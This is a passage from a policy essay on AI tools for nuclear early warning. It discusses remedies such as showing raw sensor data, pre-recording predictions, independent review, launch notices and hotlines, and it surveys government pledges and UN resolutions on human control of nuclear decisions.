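Much therefore depends on whether the observed state could still retaliate after an attack on the weapons that surveillance can find. A state with most of its weapons on hidden submarines can tolerate cameras over its missile bases, and the pictures may reassure both sides. The same cameras threaten a state whose whole deterrent is a few dozen mobile launchers. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects psychology and organisational habits to affect nuclear risk more than the technology itself.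 This is persuasive about how officers treat an alarm, but less so about vulnerability, which depends mostly on where the missiles are.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to show officers the observations without a verdict. A fictional story in War on the Rocks describes a sergeant at an American warning centre who has always checked alarms against the raw sensor data. When new machine-learning tools make those data inaccessible, he cannot tell whether an attack is real. Richter and Tom describe Chinese research that could create the same difficulty. Programs that merge data from several sensors into one result can reduce the effect of a fault in any one sensor, but officers may no longer be able to tell which sensor detected the missile. Keeping a separate assessment for each type of sensor would let them keep checking. For pre-launch warning, someone also has to select which observations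 to show, and a list of alarming ones can mislead officers as badly as a verdict.

Agencies should also record predictions in advance, for example by storing each day's estimate, with the data and software version that produced it, in a file that nobody can alter later. Without such a file, people may remember the alarms that came before a crisis and forget the rest. The tool should also make predictions that can soon be checked, such as whether launchers now in the field will return within ten days. After several hundred of these, reviewers could measure its calibration on ordinary military movements, but not how many attacks it would miss. The file would also show what the tool had estimated before the government responded, so that nobody could confuse the adversary's first moves with its reactions to that response.

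Independent reviewers can find errors that developers and users have missed. They need access to secret data and should have no stake in the tool's success. They could test the tool by feeding it ten copies of one report, removing a sensor, or repeating an adversary's reaction to an exercise to see how far the estimate rises. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the work of human analysts in a similar way in 1990, more than six years after Able Archer 83. A review during a crisis would have to be finished within hours, so the team would need to be in place already.

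Advance notice of exercises and missile launches prevents some false alarms. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. But the notice has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in 1995, but the message did not reach the radar crews.

An attacker can also use an announced exercise as cover. Suppose that notices of exercises allow the illustrative tool to ignore most harmless movements in a crisis, which cuts its false-alarm rate from 10 to 2 per cent. The chance that an alarm reflects attack preparations then rises from 0.9 to 4.5 per cent. If half of all attackers hid their preparations behind an announced exercise, and the tool ignored those preparations too, the chance would be about 2.3 per cent. That is still higher than without the notices, but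 the tool would miss more than half of all attacks. It should therefore give less weight to announced activity without ignoring it, and should flag any movement that goes beyond the notice.

A hotline, such as the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban crisis, lets one government ask another what it is doing. The answer alone is weak evidence, because an attacker would also say his intentions were peaceful. A request for action is more useful. If X asks Y to return ten launchers to their garrison and Y does so within an hour, Y has given up something an attacker would want to keep. A government can also use the line to explain its own precautions before the other side's tool registers them. None of this works if the other government does not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American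 counterpart.

Phua suggests four questions to ask before acting on a warning: whether others can see the response, whether leaders can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their options before they understand the situation. A discreet second look raises no concern on any of the four. Dispersing bombers is reversible but visible, and a public threat is visible, hard to withdraw and likely to narrow the options. None of the questions requires a probability, so they are well suited to a warning whose probability is a guess. RSIS acknowledges that delay would be an unacceptable risk in some crises.

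### Pledges and laws

Governments have concentrated on keeping people in charge of the launch decision. Few of their statements cover the information those people would use to make it.

| Statement or rule | What people must control | Does it cover pre-launch warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision | Probably |
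| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | No |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "Relevant weapons systems" | Unclear |
| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Only if the tool is part of such a system |
| India at the UN, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |

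The American policy of 2022 is the broadest of the national statements because it promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted their own versions later that year. A warning of attack informs that decision, but Chris McGuire, who worked on the policy, told ChinaTalk that the issue is the decision to use the weapons, and that AI belongs in early warning. The policy would also permit an untested estimate of attack as long as a person passed it on.

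In the narrower statement of November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, said he would not call it an agreement, only the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks, call it a valuable first step. Shanahan objects that it overshadows a harder problem, that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. A president who ordered a strike because a program wrongly reported an imminent attack would still be complying with the statement.

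It is also unclear how firm the commitment is. Saalman notes that China's white paper of November 2025 returned to older, vaguer wording about "relevant weapons systems" and did not single out nuclear ones. That wording could include warning software if China regards it as part of a weapons system, but the white paper does not define the term. A new nuclear posture review might have confirmed or changed US policy, but the United States did not publish one in 2025.

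American legislation also concentrates on the launch. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress did not pass a stricter bill from 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have barred the use of federal money to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. Even that bill would have allowed a program to advise a president that an attack was coming.

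The UN resolution comes closest to covering warning. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. A government could also argue that a program used by an intelligence agency is not part of its nuclear command system, even if the president reads the result.

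US support for even general talks on military AI has weakened. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that only Russia and North Korea voted against a resolution on the subject in 2024. A year later, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in opposing a follow-up resolution, which mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva and passed by 167 votes to 5.

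The meetings of 2026 did not fill the gap. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October, India told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). It also repeated its call for states to take nuclear weapons off high alert. Lowering alert levels would do more to reduce the danger of false warnings than the pledge on human control, because forces at low readiness cannot act on a warning quickly.

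In November, Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that a UN conference on autonomous weapons had agreed to up to two more years of discussion but had not agreed on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted regulation, but large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Binding rules might not have helped with automated early warning, because the talks concern weapons that act with little or no human oversight, and a program that writes an assessment for a president is not a weapon.

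The European Leadership Network, a London research group, recommends a halt on high-risk uses of AI in nuclear command until states agree on a framework for judging their risks. Horowitz suggests that the United States and China might agree on human involvement in early-warning systems, since both want to avoid an accidental war. Such an agreement would cover the right part of the process, but to be useful for pre-launch warning it would have to require more than a person's presence. For example, each side could commit not to raise its nuclear alert level on a software estimate alone.

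Neither government could easily verify that promise. A satellite can detect that missile crews have gone on alert, but not whether their leaders ordered the alert because of an analyst's assessment or a program's output. Launch notices are easier to enforce because the other side's sensors will detect an unannounced missile.
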